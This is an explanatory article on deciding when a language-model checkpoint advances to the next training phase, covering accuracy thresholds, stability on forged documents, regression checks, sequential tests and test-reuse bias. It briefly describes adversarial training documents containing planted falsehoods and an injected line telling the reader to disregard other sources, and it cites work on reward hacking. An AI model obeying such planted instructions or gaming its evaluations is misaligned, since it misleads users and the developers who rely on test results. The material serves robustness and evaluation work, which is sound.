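# When to move an AI model to the next training phase: accuracy thresholds, stability on adversarial content and no regression from baseline

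## What a training-phase gate is and what its three conditions test

Developers usually train a large AI model in phases, each with its own data, task difficulty or objective. A language model typically learns first to predict text from a very large collection, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then to score higher on tasks graded by a program or a person. At intervals during a phase, developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

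A training-phase gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether a checkpoint is ready for the next phase. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on the later stages of language-model training, defines it as "a fixed, pre-registered set of conditions a checkpoint must pass". Developers fix the conditions beforehand because a tired team can otherwise find some chart on which almost any checkpoint looks good.

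To pass the kind of gate discussed here, a model must meet three conditions at once: accuracy above a threshold, stable performance on adversarial content (inputs made to mislead the model), and no real loss of its earlier abilities.

### An example with two phases

Suppose a company wants a language model that answers questions from documents. It starts from a general-purpose assistant. In the first phase the model trains on questions paired with reliable documents, such as manuals, encyclopaedia entries and official statistics. In the second phase some of the documents contain planted falsehoods: a changed date, a forged statement from a public agency, a line instructing the reader to disregard all other sources. The model now has to give the true answer anyway, or report that the documents conflict. (The second phase resembles a proposal, still untested, by Phan (2026) in *The Confidence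 Collision*.)

The order matters because a model that cannot yet find an answer in an honest document will also fail on a dishonest one, and its score will not show whether it was misled or could not find the answer.

A gate stands between the two phases. Each week the company tests the latest checkpoint on questions that it has kept out of training:

- On 1,000 questions with reliable documents, the checkpoint must answer at least 85% correctly.
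- On three further sets of questions, one for each kind of planted falsehood, it must score at least 50%, and each score must lie within 5 points of the previous week's.
- On a group of older tests (arithmetic, programming, summarising, declining dangerous requests) it must score no more than 2 points below the assistant from which the first phase started. That earlier checkpoint is the baseline, and the 2 points are the regression margin.

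In symbols, the checkpoint advances only if

A training-phase gate is a check that a model must pass before it moves to the next phase of training. The model must meet three conditions. First, its accuracy must reach a set threshold. Second, for every kind of adversarial content, its score must reach a set minimum, and two measurements of that score must differ by no more than a set tolerance. Third, its score on each baseline test must not fall below the baseline score by more than the margin allowed for that test.

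Here A is accuracy on reliable documents and τ is its pass threshold. R_k is the current adversarial score, R_k′ the score of the previous checkpoint, φ the floor and ε the largest change that still counts as steady. B_j is the score on an older test, B_j⁰ the baseline's score on the same test and δ_j the regression margin. The "and" means the model must meet all three conditions. If the company averaged the scores instead, very high accuracy could offset a collapse on forged documents.

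All the numbers are arbitrary, and a real gate needs a reason for each. The 50% floor can be low because the second phase exists to teach resistance to false documents, so the checkpoint needs only enough of that skill to build on. Verma's rule of thumb is that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its own attempts scored, works best on tasks the model already solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. When the success rate is near zero, almost every attempt fails, so there is almost no success to reinforce.

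Five imaginary checkpoints show how each condition catches different problems. The adversarial column gives the worst result from the three sets for last week and this week.

| Checkpoint | Reliable documents | Planted falsehoods | Largest loss from baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 30%, then 31% | 1 point | Hold |
| B | 64% | 77%, then 78% | 1 point | Hold |
| C | 88% | 44%, then 58% | 1 point | Hold |
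| D | 89% | 61%, then 62% | 9 points, on declining dangerous requests | Hold |
| E | 87% | 57%, then 59% | 1 point | Advance |

Checkpoint A copies whatever the document states. Copying gives the right answer when the document is accurate, so only the adversarial sets expose the fault. Checkpoint B disregards the documents and answers from memory or reports a conflict. Planted falsehoods hardly affect it, but it has not learned to take answers from a document, and only the accuracy condition detects that. Checkpoint D handles both accurate and adversarial documents well but has lost a safe behaviour that neither set of questions tests, so the gate also needs the comparison with the baseline.

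An apparent gain can also hide a real regression. Verma reports that a 14-billion-parameter model seemed to gain 16.7 points on a mathematics competition when it always chose the most likely next word. The same checkpoint did worse than its baseline when it reasoned at length before answering.

The adversarial condition requires a score that is both above the floor and stable. Checkpoint C is above the floor, but it moved 14 points in a week and could as easily fall back. Checkpoint A is perfectly steady, but at only 31%. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes stability from a high score. Its method trains a language model on 15 qualities, such as accuracy and candour, and adds a new one when the scores on the current ones stop fluctuating. In the paper's words, these gates measure stability "rather than absolute mastery". *RL-ADA* (2026), which trains customer-service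 agents against an adversarial opponent, requires both. The agent must win at least 60% of the time in two consecutive matches, and its win rate must change by no more than 5 points between them.

### False passes and false holds

A gate's decision may not match the competence it is meant to detect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), an analysis of staged training for a humanoid robot, writes the decision as G (1 for advance, 0 for hold) and the competence as C. The gate can advance a model that lacks the required competence, which is a false pass, or hold back a model that has it, which is a false hold.

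In the example, a false pass sends a model like checkpoint A into the second phase. The company then uses up its limited supply of misleading documents on a model that doesn't habitually check one source against another. Later training builds on a skill the model lacks, and the company may not notice until someone asks why the second phase produced so little. Verma describes a four-step programme for a web-browsing agent in which the gates exist for this reason. The model can't leave the first step until it can produce, unaided, commands that the software can read, because the later steps would otherwise have nothing to refine.

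Some experimental evidence suggests that moving on too early harms later performance, though the effect varies with the task. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, trained agents to play a survival game one skill at a time and varied the success rate an agent needed to move on. On a task that ended in a fight with eight orcs, agents that had to reach 50% on the earlier skills later won about 30% of the time, while those that moved on at 10% levelled off at about 15% to 20%. On other tasks, the lower threshold did not harm final performance and agents reached the hard part of the game sooner, so the stricter threshold was producing false holds.

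A false hold wastes computing time and can also damage the model. Many current reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt the same question several times and then favour the better attempts. Once every attempt succeeds, none is better than the others, and Verma notes that the training signal falls to zero. Continued training on mastered material also risks what Verma calls entropy collapse, in which the variety in the model's word choices shrinks until its attempts are nearly identical, leaving it little variety with which to explore a new phase. In the example, every extra week of training on honest documents also rewards copying, so a checkpoint that is ready today may be less ready next month.

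If no model can reach a threshold, every decision will be to hold. The robot study found such a threshold in its own gate, which required the foot to be in the air for 50% of each swing. In the reference movement the robot was meant to imitate, the foot was in the air for only about 30% of the swing at the amplitude in use.

The opposite fault is a gate that passes every model. If G equals 1 at every check, its entropy H(G) is zero, and so is the mutual information I(G;C), the amount that the decision reveals about competence. *Beyond Reward Hacking* found such a gate, which raised the difficulty seven times without one refusal, at almost exactly the fastest rate the software allowed. A developer can check for the problem by testing the gate on a model that should fail. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) did so with a document-sorting system. The gate promoted two real improvements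 and blocked a deliberately corrupted version, whose score on business documents had dropped from 0.609 to 0.345.

Raising a threshold or adding a condition prevents some false passes but causes some false holds. If a competent checkpoint would meet each of three independent conditions 95 times in 100, it would meet all three only about 86 times in 100. How strict the gate should be depends on which error does more harm, and the game experiments suggest that the answer differs from skill to skill.

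### Fixed schedules, early stopping and release decisions

A fixed schedule can look like a gate, but it moves the model on after a set number of training steps, whatever its scores. With a gate, the length of each phase depends on when the model meets its thresholds. *Task-Focused Consolidation with Spaced Recall* (Bamnodkar, 2025) trained an image classifier on ten tasks in sequence. The main experiments allowed 20 epochs (passes through the data) for each task, while a gated version, which let the classifier move on only when it met its thresholds, used between 7 and 50. Some gates also contain a schedule. The method of Tong and colleagues has a "patience budget", a maximum number of steps after which training advances even if the scores have not settled, so anyone reading its logs needs to know whether settled scores or the step limit triggered each advance.

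Early stopping ends a phase because further training has stopped helping or has begun to do harm. Verma suggests intervening, for instance, when the entropy of the model's word choices stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Such a signal shows that the phase should end, but not that the model is ready for the next one, since a model can stop improving while its performance is still poor. *RL-ADA*'s rule is a mixed case because it includes a test of competence but uses it to end training, which also ends after eight matches whether or not the agent has passed.

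The decision to release a model to users usually has to be stricter than the decision to start another training phase, because no later phase will correct the model's weaknesses. A 50% score on forged documents may be enough to start teaching a model about forgeries, but it would be a poor reason to release the model to the public. Both decisions can still use similar rules. NVIDIA's documentation for its model-testing software gives sample release rules in which a loss of more than 1 point on either of two critical tests blocks the release, less important tests have a margin of 1.5 points, and a missing result on a required test prevents certification. Verma uses the word "gate" both for the step from one phase to the next and for the choice of a final model. From here on, it means only the step between phases.

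### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Writers on this subject use "calibration" for two unrelated things. In threshold calibration, developers choose the gate's pass threshold based on how noisy the test is, how a reference model or a person scores on it, and how models that passed at various levels performed later. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

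Expected calibration error is one common measure. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. A score of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

A gate can have carefully calibrated thresholds without measuring the model's confidence, but in the example there is a good case for adding confidence as a further test. Two checkpoints might both correctly answer 59% of the questions that come with forged documents. If one has low confidence in its wrong answers and the other has high confidence, they are not equally safe to build on. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) proposes a similar test for models that answer from retrieved documents. The test mixes in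 increasing amounts of misinformation and records both accuracy and the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most evidence on the three-part gate comes from work on its individual parts. Statistical theory helps explain where to set the accuracy threshold and what goes wrong when developers run the same test on checkpoint after checkpoint. Controlled experiments in which a gate decided when training advanced help show whether gating improves the final model. Other experiments measure both accuracy and adversarial performance, which shows how well one predicts the other. Comparisons before and after training reveal regressions. Tests of models that have already passed can distinguish a real skill from narrow test-taking, which is a high score without the wider ability the test is meant to measure. Case reports of gates that advanced the wrong model show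 how a gate can fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often gates fail.

Few studies have directly tested the whole rule. In a small image-classification study, Bamnodkar's gate required accuracy on the new task and retention of the old ones, but involved no adversarial content. *RL-ADA* tested competence and stability against an opponent, but its stopping rule did not compare the model's abilities with its earlier ones. Tong and colleagues tested only stability. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar gate in robotics, combining a test of current performance with a comparison to the last successful checkpoint, but it also had no separate condition for adversarial content.

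## Statistical theory: how to set the accuracy threshold

A test score is an estimate of a model's true accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and true accuracy as the average over that whole set. A different sample would give the same checkpoint a somewhat different score, so whether it meets the accuracy threshold depends partly on which questions were drawn as well as on its competence.

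When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error gives the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points on 100 questions, 1.6 on 500 and 1.1 on 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

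The company in the earlier example required 85% on 1,000 questions. A checkpoint whose true accuracy is exactly 85% would pass about half the time, one at 84% about 21% of the time, and one at 83% about 5% of the time. The threshold therefore gives strong protection only against checkpoints at 83% or below. To keep out checkpoints at 85%, the company has to require a higher score.

To find that score, the developer chooses an accuracy that is too low to advance, an accuracy that should advance, and a tolerable rate of false passes. Suppose that 85% is too low, 90% is good enough, and at most 5% of checkpoints with a true accuracy of 85% may pass. On a 500-question test, under the binomial distribution, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 85% has a 5.6% chance of at least 438 correct answers and a 4.3% chance of at least 439. The pass threshold is therefore 439 correct answers, or 87.8%.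 A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% reaches it about 95% of the time.

| Questions | Correct answers needed | Pass rate at true 85% | Pass rate at true 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 (92.0%) | 2.7% | 32% |
| 200 | 179 (89.5%) | 4.2% | 65% |
| 500 | 439 (87.8%) | 4.3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 869 (86.9%) | 4.9% | over 99% |

On a 100-question test, a threshold of 91 correct answers would be slightly too lenient, because a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 85% would reach it 5.5% of the time. A threshold of 92 would hold back 68% of checkpoints with a true accuracy of 90%, which should advance. Lowering the threshold to 88 would let through 80% of those checkpoints, but also 25% of the ones at 85%. No threshold separates the two groups well with 100 questions, and only adding more questions would fix this.

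### Noise that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which may not be true of the company's test. If ten questions concern one manual, a checkpoint that misreads the manual can miss all ten. Miller's corrected standard error accounts for the correlation between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, which left the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test the standard error rose by only 10%, so a developer has to measure the effect. If correlation doubled the standard error of the 500-question test, a checkpoint with 85% accuracy would pass about 20% of the time instead of 4.3%.

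Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, to get steadier scores, because this can change the quantity being measured. In one example, expected accuracy moved from 67% to 75%.

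The usual 95% interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable on small tests because it relies on an approximation that needs a large sample. A checkpoint that answers all of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula and stays accurate on small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The exact binomial counts in the table also avoid the problem.

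Many tests have open-ended answers that another language model, the judge, marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating those marks as if people had given them. Judges tend to favour longer or more confident answers, so a checkpoint that learned to write longer answers during the phase could score higher at the gate without being more accurate. A large sample does not remove a consistent bias. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed "almost perfectly" with human markers. The remedy is to have people mark a random subset, estimate the judge's bias from it and correct the full result.

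### Where the minimum comes from

These calculations show how far above the lowest acceptable accuracy to set the pass threshold. The developer has to choose that minimum separately and can base it on a reference score, expert judgement or results from the next phase.

A reference score is the easiest to obtain. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several in a benchmark where AI agents try to speed up the software that trains and runs other models. A faster system earns credit only if its output is still good enough. For one model that answers questions about images, the original system scored 72.73% on 847 questions, and the benchmark accepts any score within 5 points of that. The standard error at this accuracy is 1.5 points, so a faster system that is equally accurate should very rarely fail by chance.

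The developer is unlikely to set an unreachable threshold this way, since some system has already achieved the reference score. But the score measures what another system or person did, which may have little to do with what the next phase requires. Human experts might score 96% on the company's questions, while a checkpoint at 80% could learn well enough from the forged documents. The reference score is also noisy. If a system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 77% to 91%.

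Experts can set a minimum score before any model has taken the test. The Angoff method is a standard way to do this in educational testing. Each member of a panel imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 90%, 80% and 60%, the expected score is 2.3 out of 3, or about 77%. The minimum is the average of the panel members' expected scores for the whole test.

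The method bases the threshold on the test's questions, so a harder test gets a lower threshold. The company's panel would consist of people who know the second phase, and they would picture a checkpoint with just enough skill to benefit from it. This is hard because panel members often disagree even about human candidates, and language models fail on some questions that people find easy. Suppose five panel members choose thresholds of 78%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 90%. Their average is 84%, with a standard error of 2 points, which is more than the noise in a 500-question test. A larger panel would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct a mistake that all the members share about how models fail.

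Once models have taken the test, a developer can at least compare the panel's estimates with the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty from the results. These difficulty estimates would also help a developer who replaces the questions between checkpoints, since an easier set lowers the real standard even when the pass threshold stays at 439.

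The most direct evidence for a threshold comes from training checkpoints with a range of scores through the next phase, or a shortened version of it, and finding the score below which the results get worse. Zabounidis and colleagues compared two thresholds this way in their survival-game experiments, and the better choice differed between tasks. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, took a similar approach when they trained a simulated robot arm to stack cubes. The arm moved on to the next cube once its running success rate passed 90%, which in their experience balanced training time against the quality of the result.

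Their work also shows that a high score in one stage can fail to predict success in the next. In an early version, the arm learned to place the first cube while the software hid the positions of the other two. When the second stage revealed another cube, the arm could no longer place even the first, and the final success rate was 0%. The rate reached 90% in a later version where the arm could see all three cubes from the start and had to stack them in a different order each time. The problem was what the first stage taught, so a stricter threshold would not have solved it.

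Evidence from the next phase takes the most resources to gather and goes out of date when the developer changes that phase. If only passing checkpoints enter the next phase, the developer also never learns how the others would have done. Deliberately advancing a few failing checkpoints would provide that information. Later checkpoints have usually had more training as well as higher scores, so a plain correlation between the gate score and later success may overstate how well the score itself predicts success.

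The first version of a gate may have to rely on a panel or a reference score. Once a few checkpoints have gone through the next phase, their results should count for more than either, because only those results measure readiness for that phase.

### How the costs of errors move the threshold

The 5% limit on false passes is a convention. A developer who can say roughly how much each error costs can do better. In the simplest case, a checkpoint is either unready, with a true accuracy of 85%, or ready, with 90%, and the gate should advance it when

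(probability of the score if ready) / (probability of the score if unready) > (cost of a false pass / cost of a false hold) × (share unready / share ready)

If a false pass is as bad as a false hold, and ready and unready checkpoints are equally common, the right-hand side is 1. The best threshold on the 500-question test is then 439 correct, the same as under the 5% rule. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false hold, the threshold rises to 444, which passes 0.8% of unready checkpoints and holds back 17% of ready ones. If a false hold is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 434, which passes 14% of unready checkpoints and holds back 0.9% of ready ones.

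A tenfold change in relative cost thus moves the threshold by only five questions, or one percentage point. On a 100-question test, it also moves the threshold by about five questions, but that is five percentage points, from 88 to either 93 or 83. Costs matter most when the test is small, because the evidence from a large test is usually strong enough to settle the decision regardless of them.

The proportion of ready checkpoints affects the threshold in the same way as the costs. Early in a phase, when perhaps one checkpoint in eleven is ready, a high score is more likely to be luck, so the developer should raise the threshold by the same five questions.

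Wasting the company's limited supply of misleading documents is probably worse for it than another week of training, which is a reason to set the threshold above 439. A developer whose next phase uses few resources and is easy to undo might reasonably set a lower one. Holding the model back also lets the company test the next checkpoint, although repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass.

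### Sequential tests and inconclusive results

A fixed test puts 500 questions to every checkpoint, even one that gets most of the first 50 wrong. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With the same two accuracies, 85% and 90%, it works as follows:

- Start from zero and put the questions in random order.
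- For each correct answer, add ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057.
- For each wrong answer, add ln(0.10/0.15), which is −0.405.
- Advance the checkpoint if the total reaches +2.94, hold it if the total falls to −2.94, and otherwise ask another question.

The upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the tolerable rate of false passes and β is the tolerable rate of false holds, both 5% here. One wrong answer cancels about seven right ones. A checkpoint advances after 52 questions if it answers them all correctly, and is held after eight if it gets them all wrong.

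By Wald's approximations, the test needs about 243 questions on average for a checkpoint whose true accuracy is 90%, and 217 for one at 85%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 470. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer questions on average in either case. The guarantee doesn't cover checkpoints between 85% and 90%. At 87.6%, the total doesn't tend to rise or fall, so the test takes about 370 questions on average and sometimes far more.

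Developers therefore need to set a maximum number of trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method for comparing robot controllers in which the evaluator sets the error rate and this maximum in advance. The method then searches for the rule that stops earliest within those limits. Sequential testing saves the most money when each trial is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex AI agent run at 5 to 15 dollars and reports that a version of Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%. For short questions with automatic marking, the saving may not justify the extra effort.

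If the test reaches its maximum without a decision, the accurate report is that the evidence is insufficient. Bhardwaj counts a result as a pass if the whole confidence interval lies at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval lies below it, and inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200.

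By the binomial figures, such a band in the company's gate would run from 85 to 91 correct answers out of 100. Scores in that range would be inconclusive, and a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% would land there 64% of the time. A score of 92 or more would be a pass. A score of 84 or below would be a fail, since a 90% checkpoint scores that low only 4% of the time. On 500 questions, the pass range starts at 439, and a 90% checkpoint scores 438 or below less than 5% of the time, so every score below the pass range would be a fail and the band disappears.

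Wu and colleagues use a calibrated band of this kind in one of their training tasks, in which a model learns by reinforcement to solve mathematical problems with images. The gate has to establish whether an agent's faster software still trains the model in the same way. It replays fixed data through eight updates and compares seven kinds of signal with a reference run. For five of them, including the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), the error is

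e = the largest value, over all updates, of |x − r| / (a + b · max(|r|, c))

where x is the new value, r the reference value, and a, b and c are constants that set the allowance for each signal. An error of 0.5 or less is a pass, 1 or more is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive. For the total loss, a is 0.002, b is 0.02 and c is 0.01. If the reference loss is 0.10, the allowance is 0.004, so a difference of 0.002 passes, 0.003 is inconclusive and 0.004 fails.

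All seven signals must pass. An inconclusive result does not count as a pass, and the gate does not automatically run again. Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on software they knew to be sound and on software they had deliberately broken, for instance by using the wrong learning rate or omitting the updates entirely.

The gate checks software changes rather than a model's readiness for a new phase, and it doesn't measure how well the model eventually performs. The same method would still suit a training-phase gate. A developer could test several checkpoints known to be ready and several known to be unready, then set the pass boundary near the first group and the fail boundary near the second. If the two groups overlap, the test is too weak to support a gate. The developer also has to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result leads to a hold or to a set number of additional questions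 with thresholds that account for the repeated testing.

### The 85% rule

The "85% rule" comes from *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) and describes how difficult practice should be for a learner to improve fastest. Developers looking for an accuracy threshold may mistake it for scientific evidence that the threshold should be 85%.

In their model, a learner sorts items into two classes, such as odd and even digits. Each item has an easiness Δ, and the learner has a skill β. Random noise affects each decision. If the noise is normally distributed, the error rate is Φ(−βΔ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The learner adjusts itself to reduce its errors, and it improves fastest at the difficulty where a small gain in skill reduces the error rate most. Very easy items leave almost no errors to remove, and on very hard ones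 the learner is close to guessing, so a little more skill hardly helps. Learning is fastest when βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.87%, and an accuracy of about 84%.

Since the best point depends only on the product of skill and easiness, a beginner and an expert both learn fastest when they get about 85% of items right, although the expert's items are much harder. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the prediction with small neural networks, using software that kept adjusting the difficulty to hold training accuracy at a chosen level. If that level were 85%, a gate based on training accuracy would show 85% throughout training, however much the model improved. Measuring mastery requires a test whose difficulty stays fixed while the model's skill changes.

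Even as a rule about practice, 85% depends on the assumptions. With other kinds of noise, Wilson and colleagues got 82% and 75%. For reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) derives a limit on learning speed that is highest when the model solves 50% of its problems. *VICO* (2026), which rewrites visual tasks to suit a model's ability, also starts from 50% but adds a cost for changing the tasks too much. Its best success rate is

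p* = ½ + ρ(p₀ − ½)

where p₀ is the success rate on the original task and ρ, between 0 and 1, grows with the cost of changes relative to what the model still has to learn. If p₀ is 80% and ρ is 0.5, the target is 65%.

Results like these, and Verma's range of 20% to 80%, can help with the separate decision of whether the next phase's tasks are at the right level for the checkpoint. To use them, the developer has to test the checkpoint on those tasks, as the company does with its forged documents. Neither the results nor the range justifies requiring 85%, or any other figure, on the material of the phase that is ending.

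### Testing confidence calibration

To test confidence calibration, the tester records the model's confidence in each answer, either by asking the model for a percentage or by reading the probability it assigns to the answer.

The calibration error described earlier works on groups of answers, whereas the Brier score works on single ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose three checkpoints each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

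| Checkpoint | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% on every answer | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| G | 60% on every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| H | 90% on right answers, 20% on wrong ones | 60% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An accuracy threshold can't distinguish between the three checkpoints. F is badly overconfident, and both measures show it. G has a perfect calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. H is somewhat underconfident, but keeping only its confident answers would remove every error. A gate that used calibration error alone would rank G above H, so it needs the Brier score as well.

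The Brier score equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.24, so a checkpoint with a Brier score above 0.24 would score better if it gave 60% confidence in every answer. A more accurate model usually gets a lower Brier score even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so comparing the score with p(1 − p) also keeps a developer from mistaking a rise in accuracy for better confidence estimates.

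Both measures need thresholds that allow for noise. Calibration error adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy regardless of direction, so it is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the tester splits 500 answers into ten equal groups and the model is right about 85% of the time in each, chance alone produces an error of about 0.04. A threshold of 0.03 would usually fail a perfectly calibrated model. The developer can find the right allowance by simulating such a model on a test of the same size.

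The company should calculate both measures separately for honest and forged documents. If it pooled the two sets, low confidence on honest documents could offset high confidence on forged ones, and the average would look sound.

### Requiring every condition at once

A gate that requires all three conditions combines the error rates of its tests in two different ways.

Suppose each of the three tests passes a model that lacks the quality being tested at most 5% of the time. A checkpoint that lacks one of the qualities can advance only if it passes all three tests, including the one for that quality, so its chance of advancing is at most 5%, however the tests are related. The developer therefore doesn't need to make each test stricter because there are three.

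False holds add up across tests. If three independent tests each pass a good model 90% of the time, the model passes all three only 73% of the time. The figure can be as high as 90% if the same unlucky checkpoints tend to fail every test, and it falls to 70% if the failures never coincide. For a good model to pass all three tests 90% of the time, each independent test has to pass it 96.5% of the time.

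A gate with three conditions usually contains more than three comparisons. The company's gate has eleven: one for accuracy, three adversarial minimums, three limits on change from week to week, and four older tests. If a good model had an independent 90% chance of passing each comparison, it would pass the whole gate only 31% of the time. To pass the gate 90% of the time, it would need a 99% chance of passing each comparison.

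Larger tests pass good models more reliably. If a test has to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85% with a false-pass rate of 5%, it needs about 380 questions to pass good models 90% of the time, 510 to pass them 96.5% of the time, and 670 to pass them 99% of the time. The number of questions per test therefore grows fairly slowly as a developer adds conditions, although each new condition needs its own test.

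Some advice on multiple testing is meant for tests that look for evidence that an agent has got worse. Bhardwaj makes each of these tests less likely to raise an alarm when there are many scenarios, because each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. Applying the same correction to tests that look for evidence of competence would needlessly make them stricter and cause more false holds. The developer therefore has to know which error each test limits before correcting anything. The regression condition can take either form, depending on how the developer defines and tests the margin.

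The limits on change need particular care because the difference between two scores is noisier than either score. Suppose a checkpoint's true accuracy on one kind of forged document stays at 58%, and the company tests it with 100 fresh questions each week. Scores from consecutive weeks will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time. With three kinds of document, the stability condition alone would hold back about four out of five checkpoints that had not changed. With 500 questions for each kind, a single comparison would fail about 10% of the time. Asking the same questions in both weeks reduces the noise further, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores.

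## Statistical theory: what happens when the same test is used at every checkpoint

A threshold of 439 correct answers out of 500 keeps false passes to about 5% when one checkpoint is tested once. The company in the example tests a new checkpoint every week, which raises the risk of a false pass. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace the extra false passes to three causes: selection (picking the best of several candidates), repetition (testing many times) and adaptation (developing later candidates in response to earlier results on the same questions).

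### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Suppose the company trains eight versions of a checkpoint and submits the one with the highest score. If all eight have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 87.3%, because the highest of eight scores tends to be 1.4 standard errors above the mean. The chance that at least one version reaches 439 is about 30%, compared with 4.3% for a single version.

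Repetition has a similar effect over time. If a test passes an unready checkpoint with probability a, the chance of at least one false pass in m independent tries is

1 − (1 − a)^m

If a test has a 5% false-pass rate, a company that uses it on an unready model every week for 20 weeks has a 64% chance of advancing the model by luck, assuming the weekly results are independent.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerable error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each may pass an unready checkpoint at most 0.25% of the time, which raises the passing score on a 500-question test from 439 to 448. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% then passes about 65% of the time instead of 95%. Restoring the 95% pass rate would take about 900 questions.

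The 64% figure assumes new questions every week. If the company reuses the same 500, a checkpoint that has barely changed will give nearly the same answers, so 20 tests carry little more risk than one. But with reuse, the company can adapt its training to those particular questions.

If the team tries small changes to the training data and keeps only those that raise the score, it will keep the ones that happen to suit these 500 questions, even if none has any real effect. When it combines them, the chance gains add up faster than the noise. If each of P unrelated changes scored a standard errors too high, the combination scores about a√P standard errors too high. Nine useless changes that were each one standard error lucky would together look like an improvement of three standard errors, which chance alone produces about once in 740 tests. The team has run only ten tests, so the combined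 change would pass even after a Bonferroni correction.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. After each test the developer learned only whether the change had passed, and if it had, pushed further in the same direction. With an uncorrected 10% error rate for each test, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's ability to rank cases had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer both reused the test and adapted to its results, so the simulation doesn't show how much each contributed.

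### Limiting what the developer learns

A developer can only adapt to the results they see, so most remedies restrict those results. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, which adds random noise to results from a held-out test before the developer sees them. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for machine learning competitions. It updates a competitor's best score only when a new entry beats that score, and it rounds the score it reports. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but Feng and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need very large test sets to provide them.

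The strictest version reports only whether a checkpoint passed, so the number of possible histories is finite and a developer can correct for all of them. Before the fourth test, for example, the three earlier results could form eight possible histories, each of which might have led the developer to build a different candidate. Over 20 tests, there are about a million combinations of history and candidate. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among them leaves about 5 in 100 million for each, which is hard for even a good checkpoint to meet.

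A gate between two training phases can avoid most of this penalty. The model leaves the phase as soon as it passes, so before any test, every earlier result must have been a hold. The team could have planned its response to those holds before the first test, so they give it no information it could use to fit the model to the questions. If the team sees only whether the model passed or was held, a Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of tries is enough.

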